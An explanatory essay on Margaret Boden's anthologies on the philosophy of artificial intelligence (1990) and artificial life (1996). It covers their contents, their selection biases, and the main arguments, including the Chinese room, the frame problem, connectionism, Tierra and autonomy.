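# Margaret Boden's anthologies on the philosophy of artificial intelligence (1990) and artificial life (1996)

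## The two books and what Boden put in them

Margaret Boden edited two collections of papers, *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1990) and *The Philosophy of Artificial Life* (1996), for Oxford Readings in Philosophy, an Oxford University Press anthology series. In the 1990 volume, philosophers and scientists argue over whether a computer could think or understand, and what kind of computing a mind would need. The 1996 volume covers what it is to be alive, how life and mind are related, and whether anything inside a computer could be alive.

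According to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025), Boden (1936–2025) first planned to become a psychiatrist, studied medical sciences and philosophy at Cambridge, and took a doctorate in psychology at Harvard. She taught at Sussex from 1965, and the British Academy credits her with helping to develop the world's first academic programme in cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists. By 1990 she had written two long surveys of the field, *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) and *Computer Models of Mind* (1988).

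The editor of each volume in the series collects important recent writing on a philosophical subject, mostly from periodicals that a student or general reader may find hard to obtain. The editor also writes an introductory essay on the papers and the questions behind them, and adds a selective reading list. In the 1990 volume, Boden's introduction fills about the first twenty pages, and the reading list takes up five more near the end.

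### Three ways of building a model

Symbolic AI, also called classical AI, works by applying explicit rules to symbols that stand for things. A symbolic robot sent to fetch a box has symbols for the box, the room and the shut door, and rules about what each action changes. It uses these to work out a plan before it moves. Fodor and Pylyshyn, two defenders of the approach, trace such models of the mind to the structure of Turing and von Neumann machines, the designs behind the ordinary digital computer. Boden's own paper for the 1996 volume, *Autonomy and Artificiality*, first circulated as a report (Boden 1993). In it she writes that early robots worked in "toy-worlds" with flat floors and shadowless lighting, and that an unforeseen detail could stop them or trap them in pointless repetition.

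Connectionism models thought with networks of simple connected units, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes as neuron-like. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strength of the connections that carry them, and then sends out a signal of its own. The network's knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections, and it learns as those strengths change. No line of the program needs to state a rule, yet the network's behaviour can look rule-governed. Paul Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) offers an explanation. At the lower level, the network balances many "soft" numerical constraints at once, any of which can be outweighed by others. At the higher level, the result may approximate hard rules, with lapses.

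Artificial life, or A-Life, is the study of life in general by building systems, mostly in computers, that behave as living things do. Christopher Langton, a computer scientist, coined the name and organised the field's first conference in 1987. Boden's example is a simulation of flocking by creatures called Boids. Each Boid follows only three rules: it keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches its speed and direction to the average of its neighbours, and moves towards the centre of the group it can perceive. The flock holds together and flows round obstacles, and stragglers rejoin it. This is a simple case of emergence, in which a whole system has properties that its parts lack and that arise from their interaction. The simulation establishes that such local rules are enough to produce flocking. As Boden points out, students of animal behaviour would still have to test whether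 birds follow these rules.

A-Life is closely related to situated robotics, which designs robots to respond directly to their surroundings instead of relying on detailed internal plans. Researchers in both fields prefer to work from the bottom up, and they had begun to combine the two by evolving a robot's control network in simulation and then building the robot.

The relation between the two anthologies' subjects is disputed. Boden suggests that one might define AI as the abstract study of mind and A-Life as the abstract study of life. But if minds can only grow out of self-organising, adaptive systems, then all of AI is a sub-class of A-Life, and the 1996 book covers the larger subject.

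### The 1990 volume

These are the papers Boden chose, in order. The years show when each paper was first published in a journal or book, since catalogues often give only the anthology's date.

| | Author | Title | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts | A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity | 1943 |
| 2 | Alan Turing | Computing Machinery and Intelligence | 1950 |
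| 3 | John Searle | Minds, Brains, and Programs | 1980 |
| 4 | Margaret Boden | Escaping from the Chinese Room | 1988 |
| 5 | Allen Newell and Herbert Simon | Computer Science as Empirical Enquiry: Symbols and Search | 1976 |
| 6 | David Marr | Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View | 1977 |
| 7 | Daniel Dennett | Cognitive Wheels: The Frame Problem of AI | 1984 |
| 8 | Patrick Hayes | The Naive Physics Manifesto | 1979 |
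| 9 | Drew McDermott | A Critique of Pure Reason | 1987 |
| 10 | Aaron Sloman | Motives, Mechanisms, and Emotions | 1987 |
| 11 | Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart | Distributed Representations | 1986 |
| 12 | Andy Clark | Connectionism, Competence, and Explanation | 1990 |
| 13 | Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus | Making a Mind Versus Modelling the Brain | 1988 |
| 14 | Paul Churchland | Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology | 1986 |
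| 15 | Adrian Cussins | The Connectionist Construction of Concepts | 1990 |

Two of these papers had circulated earlier as reports from Boden's department. The University of Sussex's *Cognitive Science Research Papers 1982-2011* lists Sloman's under 1986 and Boden's under 1987.

A reviewer in *Minds and Machines*, whom the publisher quotes in its description of Boden's collection, counted fifteen essays and noted that all but one had appeared before. The exception is almost certainly the last essay, *The connectionist construction of concepts* (Cussins 1990), since the online archive PhilArchive lists the anthology as its original place of publication. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (Clark 1990) had not yet appeared in a journal either when the anthology went on sale on 26 April, but the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published it that June. The reviewer presumably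 counted it as a journal article because it had been published there by the time of the review.

Cussins's paper is also the longest in the book, running from page 368 to around page 440, roughly twice the length of any other. Largely because of it, the last five papers, all on connectionism or the brain, take up nearly half the pages although they are only a third of the titles. The book gives these subjects more space than its list of authors, with Turing, Searle, Newell and Simon near the top, might suggest.

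The fifteen papers fall into three clusters by date. McCulloch and Pitts's paper and Turing's represent the beginnings of the field. Nothing follows for twenty-six years, so the 1960s, when researchers built the first famous symbolic AI programs, appear only in later authors' recollections. Four papers date from 1976 to 1980 and the remaining nine from 1984 to 1990. Eight of the fifteen were at most four years old when the book came out, which fits the series' request for recent writing. The choice of sources also fits that request, since ten of the fourteen reprints come from journals (counting Clark's) and four from books.

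### The 1996 volume

Boden divided the second book into five parts. Part I gives a general overview in two papers, Langton's manifesto for the field and Boden's comparison of A-Life with AI. Part II gives examples of research, starting with the ecologist Thomas Ray's account of his simulated evolving organisms. Part III compares A-Life's styles of explanation with those of AI and cognitive science, and contains the papers by Wheeler, Kirsh, Clark and Hendriks-Jansen. In Part IV, Matthews, Godfrey-Smith and Bedau discuss the concept of life. In Part V, Sober and Pattee discuss functionalism, the view that what makes a system alive (or a state mental) is what it does, whatever it is made of. They focus on strong A-Life, the claim that some computer-based creatures would be alive, and not only simulations of life.

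| | Author | Title | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Christopher Langton | Artificial Life | 1989 |
| 2 | Margaret Boden | Autonomy and Artificiality | 1993 (as a report) |
| 3 | Thomas Ray | An Approach to the Synthesis of Life | 1992 |
| 4 | Richard Burian and Robert Richardson | Form and Order in Evolutionary Biology | 1991 |
| 5 | John Maynard Smith | Evolution – Natural and Artificial | 1996 (new) |
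| 6 | David McFarland | Animals as Cost-Based Robots | 1992 |
| 7 | Michael Wheeler | From Robots to Rothko: The Bringing Forth of Worlds | 1996 (new) |
| 8 | David Kirsh | Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man? | 1991 |
| 9 | Andy Clark | Happy Couplings: Emergence and Explanatory Interlock | 1996 (new) |
| 10 | Horst Hendriks-Jansen | In Praise of Interactive Emergence, Or Why Explanations Don't Have to Wait for Implementations | 1994 |
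| 11 | Gareth Matthews | Aristotle on Life | 1992 |
| 12 | Peter Godfrey-Smith | Spencer and Dewey on Life and Mind | 1994 |
| 13 | Mark Bedau | The Nature of Life | 1996 (new) |
| 14 | Elliott Sober | Learning from Functionalism – Prospects for Strong Artificial Life | 1992 |
| 15 | Howard Pattee | Simulations, Realizations, and Theories of Life | 1989 |

Most of the dates for the reprints come from Libarynth's *A Philosophy of Artificial Life Bibliography*, an enlarged version of a list by the philosopher Brian Keeley. It lists Boden's own paper only under 1996, but the Sussex report is dated November 1993 and mentions another planned place of publication, the *AISB Quarterly*, a periodical of the British society for AI. Ray's and Sober's papers come from the proceedings of the second A-Life conference, which bibliographers date to either 1991 or 1992. Langton updated the manifesto for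 the anthology, and Godfrey-Smith made minor revisions to his paper.

The 1996 book has eleven reprints and four new papers, compared with fourteen and one in 1990. The reprints also come from different kinds of sources. Six first appeared in the proceedings of A-Life conferences, and only three (Kirsh's, McFarland's and Boden's) in periodicals. The series usually expected an editor to search the journals, which suited this young field rather badly because its members had published mostly for one another, in conference volumes.

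### What the selection favours

The oldest paper in the 1996 volume was seven years old at publication, compared with forty-seven for the oldest in the 1990 volume. This is partly because A-Life had gone by that name for less than a decade. But John von Neumann had designed a self-reproducing automaton around the middle of the century, and Turing had published a mathematical theory of biological form in 1952. Boden could have opened the second book with one of these precursors, as she opened the first with McCulloch and Pitts. Instead, she left von Neumann to Langton's historical overview and covered older ideas through modern commentators on Aristotle, Herbert Spencer and John Dewey.

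People trained in philosophy also wrote more of the second book. In 1990 working scientists wrote seven of the papers, if Turing and the logician Pitts count as scientists, and philosophers wrote six. The other two are harder to classify, because Sloman had moved from philosophy into AI and the Dreyfus brothers were a philosopher and an operations researcher. In 1996 scientists wrote five papers (Langton, Ray, Maynard Smith, McFarland and Pattee), and people trained in philosophy wrote the other ten.

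The second count is approximate because some contributors are hard to classify, such as Kirsh, who worked in cognitive science. In *Lively fights of fancy* (1997), a review for *Times Higher Education*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad attributed three of the more speculative chapters, one of which invokes Heidegger, to non-philosophers philosophising. Still, the overall difference between the fields seems clear. The philosophy of AI had a stock of papers by practitioners that philosophers had argued over for years, while A-Life was only beginning to build one.

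Sussex is prominent in both books. Boden, Clark and Sloman all worked there when the first appeared. Of the contributors to the second, Boden, Wheeler and Hendriks-Jansen had all issued reports in the University of Sussex series, Clark had taught there until a few years before, and Maynard Smith was the university's best-known biologist. Three of the four new papers came from this group. An editor short of material to reprint will naturally turn to colleagues, and Sussex was a good place to find contributors, since Dave Cliff, Inman Harvey and Philip Husbands were evolving robot controllers there in the early 1990s. Even so, a student who used the 1996 volume as a guide to the field would get a view shaped partly by Sussex.

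The anthologies include nothing by some of the people they discuss. The 1990 volume omits Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 attack on connectionism, probably the best-known defence of symbolic models against the newer approach. The 1996 volume covers Rodney Brooks, the leading advocate of situated robotics, through Kirsh's criticism, and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman through Burian and Richardson's. Limited space must have been part of the reason. As a result, both books contain more assessment of certain programmes than statement of them.

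Boden included a chapter of her own in each book. Her chapter in the 1990 book is a reply to Searle's paper, which comes directly before it, and the book includes no rejoinder from Searle. Her chapter in the 1996 book helps to introduce the field. She is the only woman who contributed to either volume.

Clark is the only other author to appear in both books. His two papers, one on connectionist networks and the other on emergence, are about what someone explains by building a working model of this kind, and at what level.

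## The 1990 volume: symbolic AI, its critics and connectionism

Much of the 1990 volume is a response to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

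According to a review in *AI Magazine*, Boden's introduction defines AI as "the science of intelligence in general" and places it at the centre of cognitive science. The review describes three kinds of criticism of Turing's position. Some critics hold that nothing has a mind without conscious experience, however well it behaves. Others say that a machine could pass Turing's test and still understand nothing, because it would lack intentionality, the property of being about something, as beliefs are. A third group doubts that any computer could match the depth, range and flexibility of human minds. The web page *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence by Margaret Boden* repeats the review's wording.

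The papers fit this scheme rather loosely. No paper in the book really defends the objection from consciousness. Its best-known statement there is in Turing's paper, which quotes the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson's demand that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people.

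The review places David Marr, Daniel Dennett and Drew McDermott among those who doubt that computers can match human performance, but none of them argues that it is impossible. Marr, who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted AI to succeed and criticized his colleagues' methods. He wanted researchers to establish what problem a program solves, and why that is the right problem, before they wrote it. He thought a program that only imitated human performance taught them little. He accepted that some abilities might have no simple theory, because they arise from many processes acting at once.

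### A neuron as a piece of logic

The opening paper is a precursor of both symbolic AI and connectionism. The historian Tara Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often call it a landmark of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as a unit that either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock. It fires if enough of its inputs were active on the tick before. The number it needs is its threshold. Here is a unit with two inputs:

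| Input A | Input B | Signals received | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | silent | silent |
| on | off | 1 | silent | fires |
| off | on | 1 | silent | fires |
| on | on | 2 | fires | fires |

The unit computes AND with a threshold of 2 and OR with a threshold of 1. McCulloch and Pitts also allowed inhibitory inputs, any one of which keeps the unit silent. If B is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the unit computes "A and not B". They proved that a net without loops can realise any statement built from these operations, unless the statement requires a unit to fire when all the inputs have been silent.

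Their worked example is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but cold if it stays there. If the cold receptor fires on tick 1 and is silent on tick 2, a few units detect "cold, then no cold", and the neuron for heat fires on tick 4. If the receptor keeps firing, another unit detects "cold, then cold again", and only the neuron for cold responds while the contact lasts.

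Nets with loops are harder to analyse, because activity can circulate in them indefinitely and preserve a trace of the past. McCulloch and Pitts added that a net with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Researchers in symbolic AI could take from the paper the idea that thinking might be logic, whatever carries it out, while connectionists could take the idea that a net's abilities depend on its wiring. The paper had no theory of how nets learn. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a fixed net with loops can reproduce the effects of changing connections, but they denied that real learning worked this way.

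McCulloch and Pitts also concluded that, since each neuron's firing corresponds to a proposition, all mental events have an intentional character. Searle, whose paper comes two places later in the book, rejects the idea that intentionality requires so little.

The two lines of research later became rivals. Seymour Papert told the story as a fairy tale in the 1988 artificial intelligence issue of the journal *Daedalus*, where the Dreyfus brothers' chapter first appeared. In his version, cybernetics had two daughters, one who built models from idealised neurons and one who built them from programs. When defence money arrived in the 1960s, the programming sister wanted all of it, and sent Papert and Marvin Minsky to kill the other with their book *Perceptrons*. Papert admitted to some hostility, but said the book had demonstrated much less than people thought. It exposed serious limits in nets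 with a single layer.

One of those limits is that a single unit cannot fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It must not fire when both are off, so its threshold has to be above zero. Each input alone must reach that threshold, but then both together exceed it, and the unit fires when it should not. A second layer solves the problem, provided there is a way to train it.

### Symbols as the whole of intelligence

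Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's chapter contains the boldest claim for symbolic AI. In the extracts collected in *Lecture 2 Quotes*, they define a physical symbol system as a machine that produces an evolving collection of symbol structures. Its processes create, modify, copy and destroy those structures. They claim that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

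Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* quotes Newell and Simon's explanation of the two adjectives. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis, which evidence from programs and human psychology could support or undermine. They also proposed how symbols come to be about things. In their view, an expression designates an object if having the expression enables the system to affect the object, or to behave in ways that depend on it.

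### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. Searle does not object to using computers as tools for testing theories of the mind. The paper's example is the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program with general information about restaurants could answer no, even though the story doesn't include this.

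The thought experiment puts a person in the computer's place:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. A second batch arrives, with rules in English for matching its characters to those of the first. The rules identify characters only by their shapes.
3. A third batch arrives, with more rules, which tell him what characters to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program, and what he hands back answers.
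5. He becomes so quick, and the rules so good, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

He also answers questions about English stories equally well, and he understands them. He understands none of the Chinese, although he has everything the program could give a computer. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Researchers had told Searle that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still know no Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that some of the characters reaching the man would then come from the camera, and some that he hands out would move the limbs, but he would not know this and would learn nothing from it. Others proposed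 simulating each neuron of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man doing this with water pipes and valves, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

Searle says that brains have causal powers that produce intentionality, much as other tissues produce milk or sugar. He sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched.

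In *Escaping from the Chinese Room*, Boden (1988) rejects both the claim that purely formal theories cannot help to explain the mind and the claim that computer hardware obviously lacks the right powers. On the second claim, she argues that Searle has not shown that brain tissue matters for anything except what it does. Scientists know how chlorophyll helps to make sugar, but not how nerve cells produce meaning. What they do understand about nerve cells is largely how they pass signals, which other materials might also do. The university course notes *Robot Intentionality II* illustrate the point with billiards, where structure is what counts and cubes made of the same material as the balls would ruin the game.

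Boden also thinks Searle's answer to the robot objection puts understanding in the wrong place. He imagines a whole English-speaking man where the robot's brain should be, but in her view it is the person, not the brain, who understands English or Chinese.

Her other argument, which she calls the English reply, starts from Searle's assumption that the man understands the rule-book, without which he could not do his job. In a passage reproduced in the philosophy assignment *Problem Set 04*, Boden works out how much English this takes. He could forget 99 per cent of his vocabulary, including "restaurant", but he may still need "find", "compare" and "two". He must also understand conditional sentences and very likely negation and order in time. This fragment of English is equivalent to the programming language that a computer doing the same task would understand. In her view, understanding a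 word is partly a matter of the word setting off the right mental activity. A program's instructions also set off activity in the machine, so running a program involves a very limited kind of understanding and is more than shuffling meaningless shapes.

Searle has answers to both arguments. He accepts that Martians made of something other than nerve tissue might have minds, and calls this an empirical question. But he denies that a program can supply the powers a mind needs, since the same program can run on water pipes. His position is incomplete, though, because he does not say which powers matter or how anyone could recognise them in a Martian.

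Searle can answer the English reply by saying that the man already understood English before he entered the room, and that the program neither improved his English nor gave him any understanding of Chinese. An electronic computer has no English speaker inside, only circuits that respond to instructions, and the dispute is over whether that response counts as understanding. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle later reduced the argument to the principle that syntax, the form of symbols, is not sufficient for semantics, their meaning.

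Boden's reply seems to seriously weaken the claim that a computer's understanding is exactly zero. It does much less to show that a computer could understand a story about a hamburger. Ron Chrisley accepts roughly this division in *Weak Strong AI*, which defends the English reply but claims only that running a program can give a computer understanding in some cases. Nasuto and Bishop, in *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, hold that no one has decisively rebutted Searle's argument. Many AI researchers thought the systems reply had already refuted it.

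### What a robot can ignore

The frame problem is about performance, specifically how a reasoner can tell which facts an action leaves unchanged, or which are relevant, without checking them all. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett introduces it with a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls out the wagon that holds the battery. It knew the bomb was also on the wagon, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb too.

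Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their next model, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant ones.

The frame problem is named after the "frame axioms" of early planning programs, which used formal logic to deduce what an action would do. Such a program needs one axiom to deduce that a blue block stays blue when the robot moves it, another for when the robot picks it up, and another for when the robot gives it away. A single axiom saying that blue things always stay blue would be false, because someone may paint them. With 50 kinds of action and 100 properties to track, a programmer might have to write 5,000 axioms, nearly all of them stating that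 an action leaves a property unchanged.

Assuming that an action changes only what its definition mentions would repeat R1's mistake. Minsky had pointed out that adding rules about relevance does not help either, because in ordinary logic extra axioms never remove a conclusion. The program still derives all the useless conclusions, along with statements that they are useless.

Dennett argues that better knowledge of the world would not solve the problem. R1D1 could know the exact probability of every effect of its action and still be unable to find the important one in time. He suspects that the existing proposals are "cognitive wheels", designs that may work well as engineering but are profoundly unbiological, like wheels, which large animals don't have. Yet he credits AI with discovering a difficulty that philosophers had missed. Any theory of the mind has to explain how people make a midnight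 snack without considering everything they know.

Patrick Hayes, who had named the frame problem with John McCarthy, wanted to attack it on a larger scale. His manifesto proposes that researchers write down, in formal logic, much of what everybody knows about the physical world, such as what liquids do when a cup tips over. They should postpone the question of how a program would use this knowledge. Hayes would describe "histories", bounded pieces of space and time, instead of snapshots of the whole world. If two histories never meet, a reasoner need not check whether one affects the other. Dennett found such ideas tempting but thought they were still handwaving.

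McDermott had belonged to the same camp. With Jon Doyle he had developed a non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, as when someone planning to row across a river learns that there are no oars. But in 1986 he and Steve Hanks found a simple case that such logics could not handle. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. If as little as possible changes without a reason, the gun should stay loaded and the man should die. But the logic equally permits a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man lives. Each story contains one exception to the rule that things stay as they are, so the logic provides no basis for choosing the sensible one.

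By 1987 McDermott had given up on Hayes's programme. Hayes's order of work, knowledge first and its use later, makes sense only if most thinking is deduction, and much of it is not. Someone who sees a wet floor can reasonably suspect a leaking pipe but cannot deduce it. McDermott concluded that researchers could not write down what people know without also saying what a program would do with it. A careful description of common sense could still help whoever writes that program, but the criticism is damaging because McDermott had tried Hayes's approach himself.

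Aaron Sloman's starting point is that time and knowledge are limited. He argues in his chapter that any creature with many motives needs mechanisms that let urgent motives interrupt it, and that emotions arise from these mechanisms.

### Patterns instead of symbols

The publisher's description of Boden's collection includes the question of whether connectionist computers could really understand even if digital ones cannot. In their chapter, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart explain what might make connectionist computers different. They can use distributed representation, in which every unit takes part in coding many items. For example, four units that are each either on or off can code only four items if each unit stands for one item, but they can code 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) if each item is a pattern across all four units.

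Using patterns saves units but makes it harder to represent two items at once. A network with one unit for each item can do this by turning on both units. With patterns, 1100 and 0011 combine to make 1111, which may be the code for something else. But overlap between patterns also helps the network generalize. If the codes for chimpanzee and gorilla share most of their active units, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will tend to apply this to gorillas too, without anyone writing a rule about apes. Hinton and his co-authors saw patterns as a way to implement symbolic schemes rather than replace them, and thought that implementing them this way brought unexpected abilities.

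Andy Clark thinks connectionism changes the order of explanation. Marr wanted researchers to develop a theory of the task before writing a program. A connectionist may train a network until it works and only then investigate what it has learned, for instance by checking which inputs it treats as similar. Smolensky had argued that symbolic rules approximately describe what a network does. Clark warns that the network need not contain those rules, even tacitly, so a successful symbolic description may explain little about how the network performs the task.

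Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus welcome the networks' return, but are less confident about where it will lead. They trace symbolic AI to a long philosophical tradition that treats understanding as the possession of explicit representations, and they think it has failed to capture common sense. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, reports that Hubert Dreyfus similarly blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. Networks can learn without a theory of their subject, but to generalise as people do, a network may require human needs, a human body and a place in a human culture. The Dreyfuses therefore think networks, too, have a very long way to go.

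Adrian Cussins makes the most ambitious use of connectionism, to explain how a creature comes to have concepts at all. Symbolic AI starts with concepts and combines them. An animal may be able to find water from some places but not others, which shows some grasp of its surroundings but not the concept of a place. As it learns to find its way from anywhere to anywhere, its abilities depend less on where it is, and something like a concept emerges. Cussins argues that networks could model this gradual construction, which a system that begins with ready-made symbols cannot. Paul Churchland suggests that layers of neurons in the brain represent things as points in a space of possible states and compute by transforming one set of coordinates into another.

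None of this exempts connectionism from the Chinese room argument. Most connectionist networks run as programs on digital computers, and the man in the room could do their calculations by hand. In Scientific American (1990), a few months before the book appeared, Searle replaced him with a gymnasium full of English speakers, each doing the job of one unit, and concluded that still nobody understood Chinese. The English reply also has less support here, because the man needs to understand little more than "add", "multiply" and "compare" to run a network.

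### The criticisms in late 2026

Neural networks have since done the most to weaken the doubt about performance. They now prove theorems that had been open for decades, so it is no longer plausible that human thought goes deeper than computers can in every demanding field. The doubt about flexibility is harder to dismiss, because these networks can still fail questions that people find easy, especially when they have to answer correctly every time. The remaining doubt is therefore mostly about reliability.

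The theorems do not refute Searle, because his thought experiment assumes perfect performance. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a machine that does better on tests only comes closer to the situation Searle described. The failures do not vindicate him either, since people also make mistakes about things they understand. Test scores cannot settle the disagreement between Boden and Searle, which is about what gives a symbol its meaning. Boden attributes meaning to what the symbol causes a system to do, while Searle attributes it to powers of the brain that he leaves unspecified.

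## The 1996 volume: what artificial life says about life and mind

In her introduction to the 1996 volume, Boden calls self-organization the central concept of A-Life, apart from life itself. She defines it as the emergence and persistence of order in something that was less ordered before. The order has to come from the system's own character, often in interaction with its surroundings, and not from an outside designer. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1998) points out that self-organization is not enough for life. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, two mixed liquids spontaneously form whorls and circles, and nobody thinks the mixture is alive. But she regards the other familiar signs of life, such as growth, reproduction and adaptation, as aspects of self-organization.

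Boden describes emergent properties as ones that we can explain, but not express, in terms of lower-level properties. Her example is Craig Reynolds's Boids, a flocking simulation in which each bird follows three local rules. The flock can divide around a building and rejoin, but no single bird divides or tries to reunite the flock, so the description fits only the flock.

Boden adds that people can have an explanation of something emergent without understanding it. Anyone who knows the three rules can see why Boids flock. The pictures bred by Karl Sims's program are harder to understand. The program displays twenty images, a person picks one or two, and the program mutates or combines the formulas behind them to make the next set. Sims can look up the formula for any picture but cannot always tell why it produces that picture.

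### Evolution inside a computer

Thomas Ray's Tierra is the book's most detailed example of A-Life research. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray says he intends "to synthesize rather than simulate life". He counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, and computer viruses meet only the first condition.

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory usually has room for 60,000 instructions. It contains short programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time, which Ray compares to energy, and for memory, which he compares to space. A program cannot overwrite another program's memory, but it can read and run the code there. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes older programs first, but a program that makes errors moves closer to deletion.

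Random changes provide the variation. One bit in memory flips for about every 10,000 instructions the system executes, and copying adds about one error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Some instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result.

Ray began each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which he had designed only to copy itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, calculates its length, and copies everything in between. If one particular bit flips, a marker in the middle turns into a marker for the end. The program then calculates its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacks the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but it can act as a parasite by running the copying routine of a complete program that is close enough in memory.

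Programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to these parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that got round the resistance. Hyper-parasites took over the processor of a parasite that ran their copying routine and used it to copy themselves. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites to extinction, programs appeared that could reproduce only in groups, followed by cheaters that exploited the groups. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times faster than the ancestor.

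Tierra shows that something very like parasitism can evolve without anyone programming it. But Ray's definition of life more or less settles in advance that the programs are alive, so Tierra is not evidence that they are. Ray also explains that the programs pose no danger because, on the real computer, they are "nothing more than data", which is much the same as what a sceptic about strong A-Life would say.

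### Langton's argument about material

The case for calling such programs alive depends on the idea that life is a matter of organization, not material. Langton points out in *Artificial Life* that biologists have only one example to study, the carbon-based life on Earth, so they cannot easily tell which of its features are essential and which are accidents of history. He wants to create other examples and study "life-as-it-could-be".

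He then compares life with machinery. Logicians in the early twentieth century learned to specify a machine by abstract rules, whatever it was built from. Von Neumann took the same approach to reproduction, imagining a machine that builds whatever a description specifies. Given a description of itself, it builds another machine like itself, then copies the description and attaches the copy to the offspring. It uses the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

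In Langton's view, the living things would be patterns of information inside the computer. He does not claim that the computer itself would be alive, and he warns against describing life as a computation.

Von Neumann's machine is good evidence that reproduction depends on organization, but it leaves open whether all the other properties of life do too. Von Neumann warned that his method left out how real particles and molecules make up the machine's parts, which he considered half of the problem and possibly the more important half. Langton replies that this matters for explaining how life arose from chemistry, but not for explaining how lifelike behaviour can arise at all. The reply is fair, but it defends the study of lifelike behaviour better than it defends strong A-Life.

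### Insects, planners and people

Boden's own chapter is about autonomy. She begins with American workers who told the writer Studs Terkel that their jobs had turned them into machines or robots, and asks whether AI threatens people's sense of being in control of themselves.

She finds two opposing intuitions about autonomy. One is that a creature has less autonomy if its surroundings determine what it does, as with Herbert Simon's ant, whose winding path is only a series of simple reactions to obstacles. The other, common in A-Life and situated robotics, is that a creature following a plan in its head is a puppet, because someone else put the planning program there. On this view, an insect-like robot is more autonomous, since its own structure suits it to its surroundings.

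Boden reconciles the two by treating autonomy as a matter of degree, with three dimensions. She does not rank particular creatures, but her criteria suggest this comparison:

| | Insect-like robot | Planning robot | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its history shape its responses? | Little, as it reacts mainly to what is present | Somewhat, through stored information and plans | Very much |
| Did it generate its own controls? | Not if engineers designed them, partly if they evolved | Hardly, as programmers wrote them | To a large extent |
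| Can it reflect on its controls and change them? | No | In a limited way, by revising parts of a plan | Yes |

The person ranks first in every row, but neither robot clearly beats the other. An evolved robot does better in the second row. In simulations by Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, robots began with both eyes and whiskers. If a task did not require whiskers, the whiskers could lose their links to the control network, and the eyes could take over the units the whiskers had used. Nobody had planned this, but the researchers had chosen the task, so the robots' controls were only partly their own.

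The last row favours symbolic AI. Boden thinks artificial insects cannot help explain conscious deliberation, and that connectionist networks cannot yet do so. Deliberation seems to proceed one step at a time and to involve thinking about one's own thoughts, which symbolic AI had studied in its work on planning. In her account, A-Life therefore supplements symbolic AI rather than replacing it.

David Kirsh reaches a similar conclusion by asking how far behaviour can go without concepts. He argues against Rodney Brooks, whose position he summarises as the claim that 97 per cent of human activity is concept-free and relies on control mechanisms people share with insects. Kirsh accepts that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts if its senses pick out the right features of its surroundings. But he argues that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts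 or become much simpler with them. For example, a person cannot react to a meeting next Tuesday in the way a robot reacts to a wall it must avoid. The percentage matters less than whether the remaining 3 per cent includes most of what people want a theory of mind to explain.

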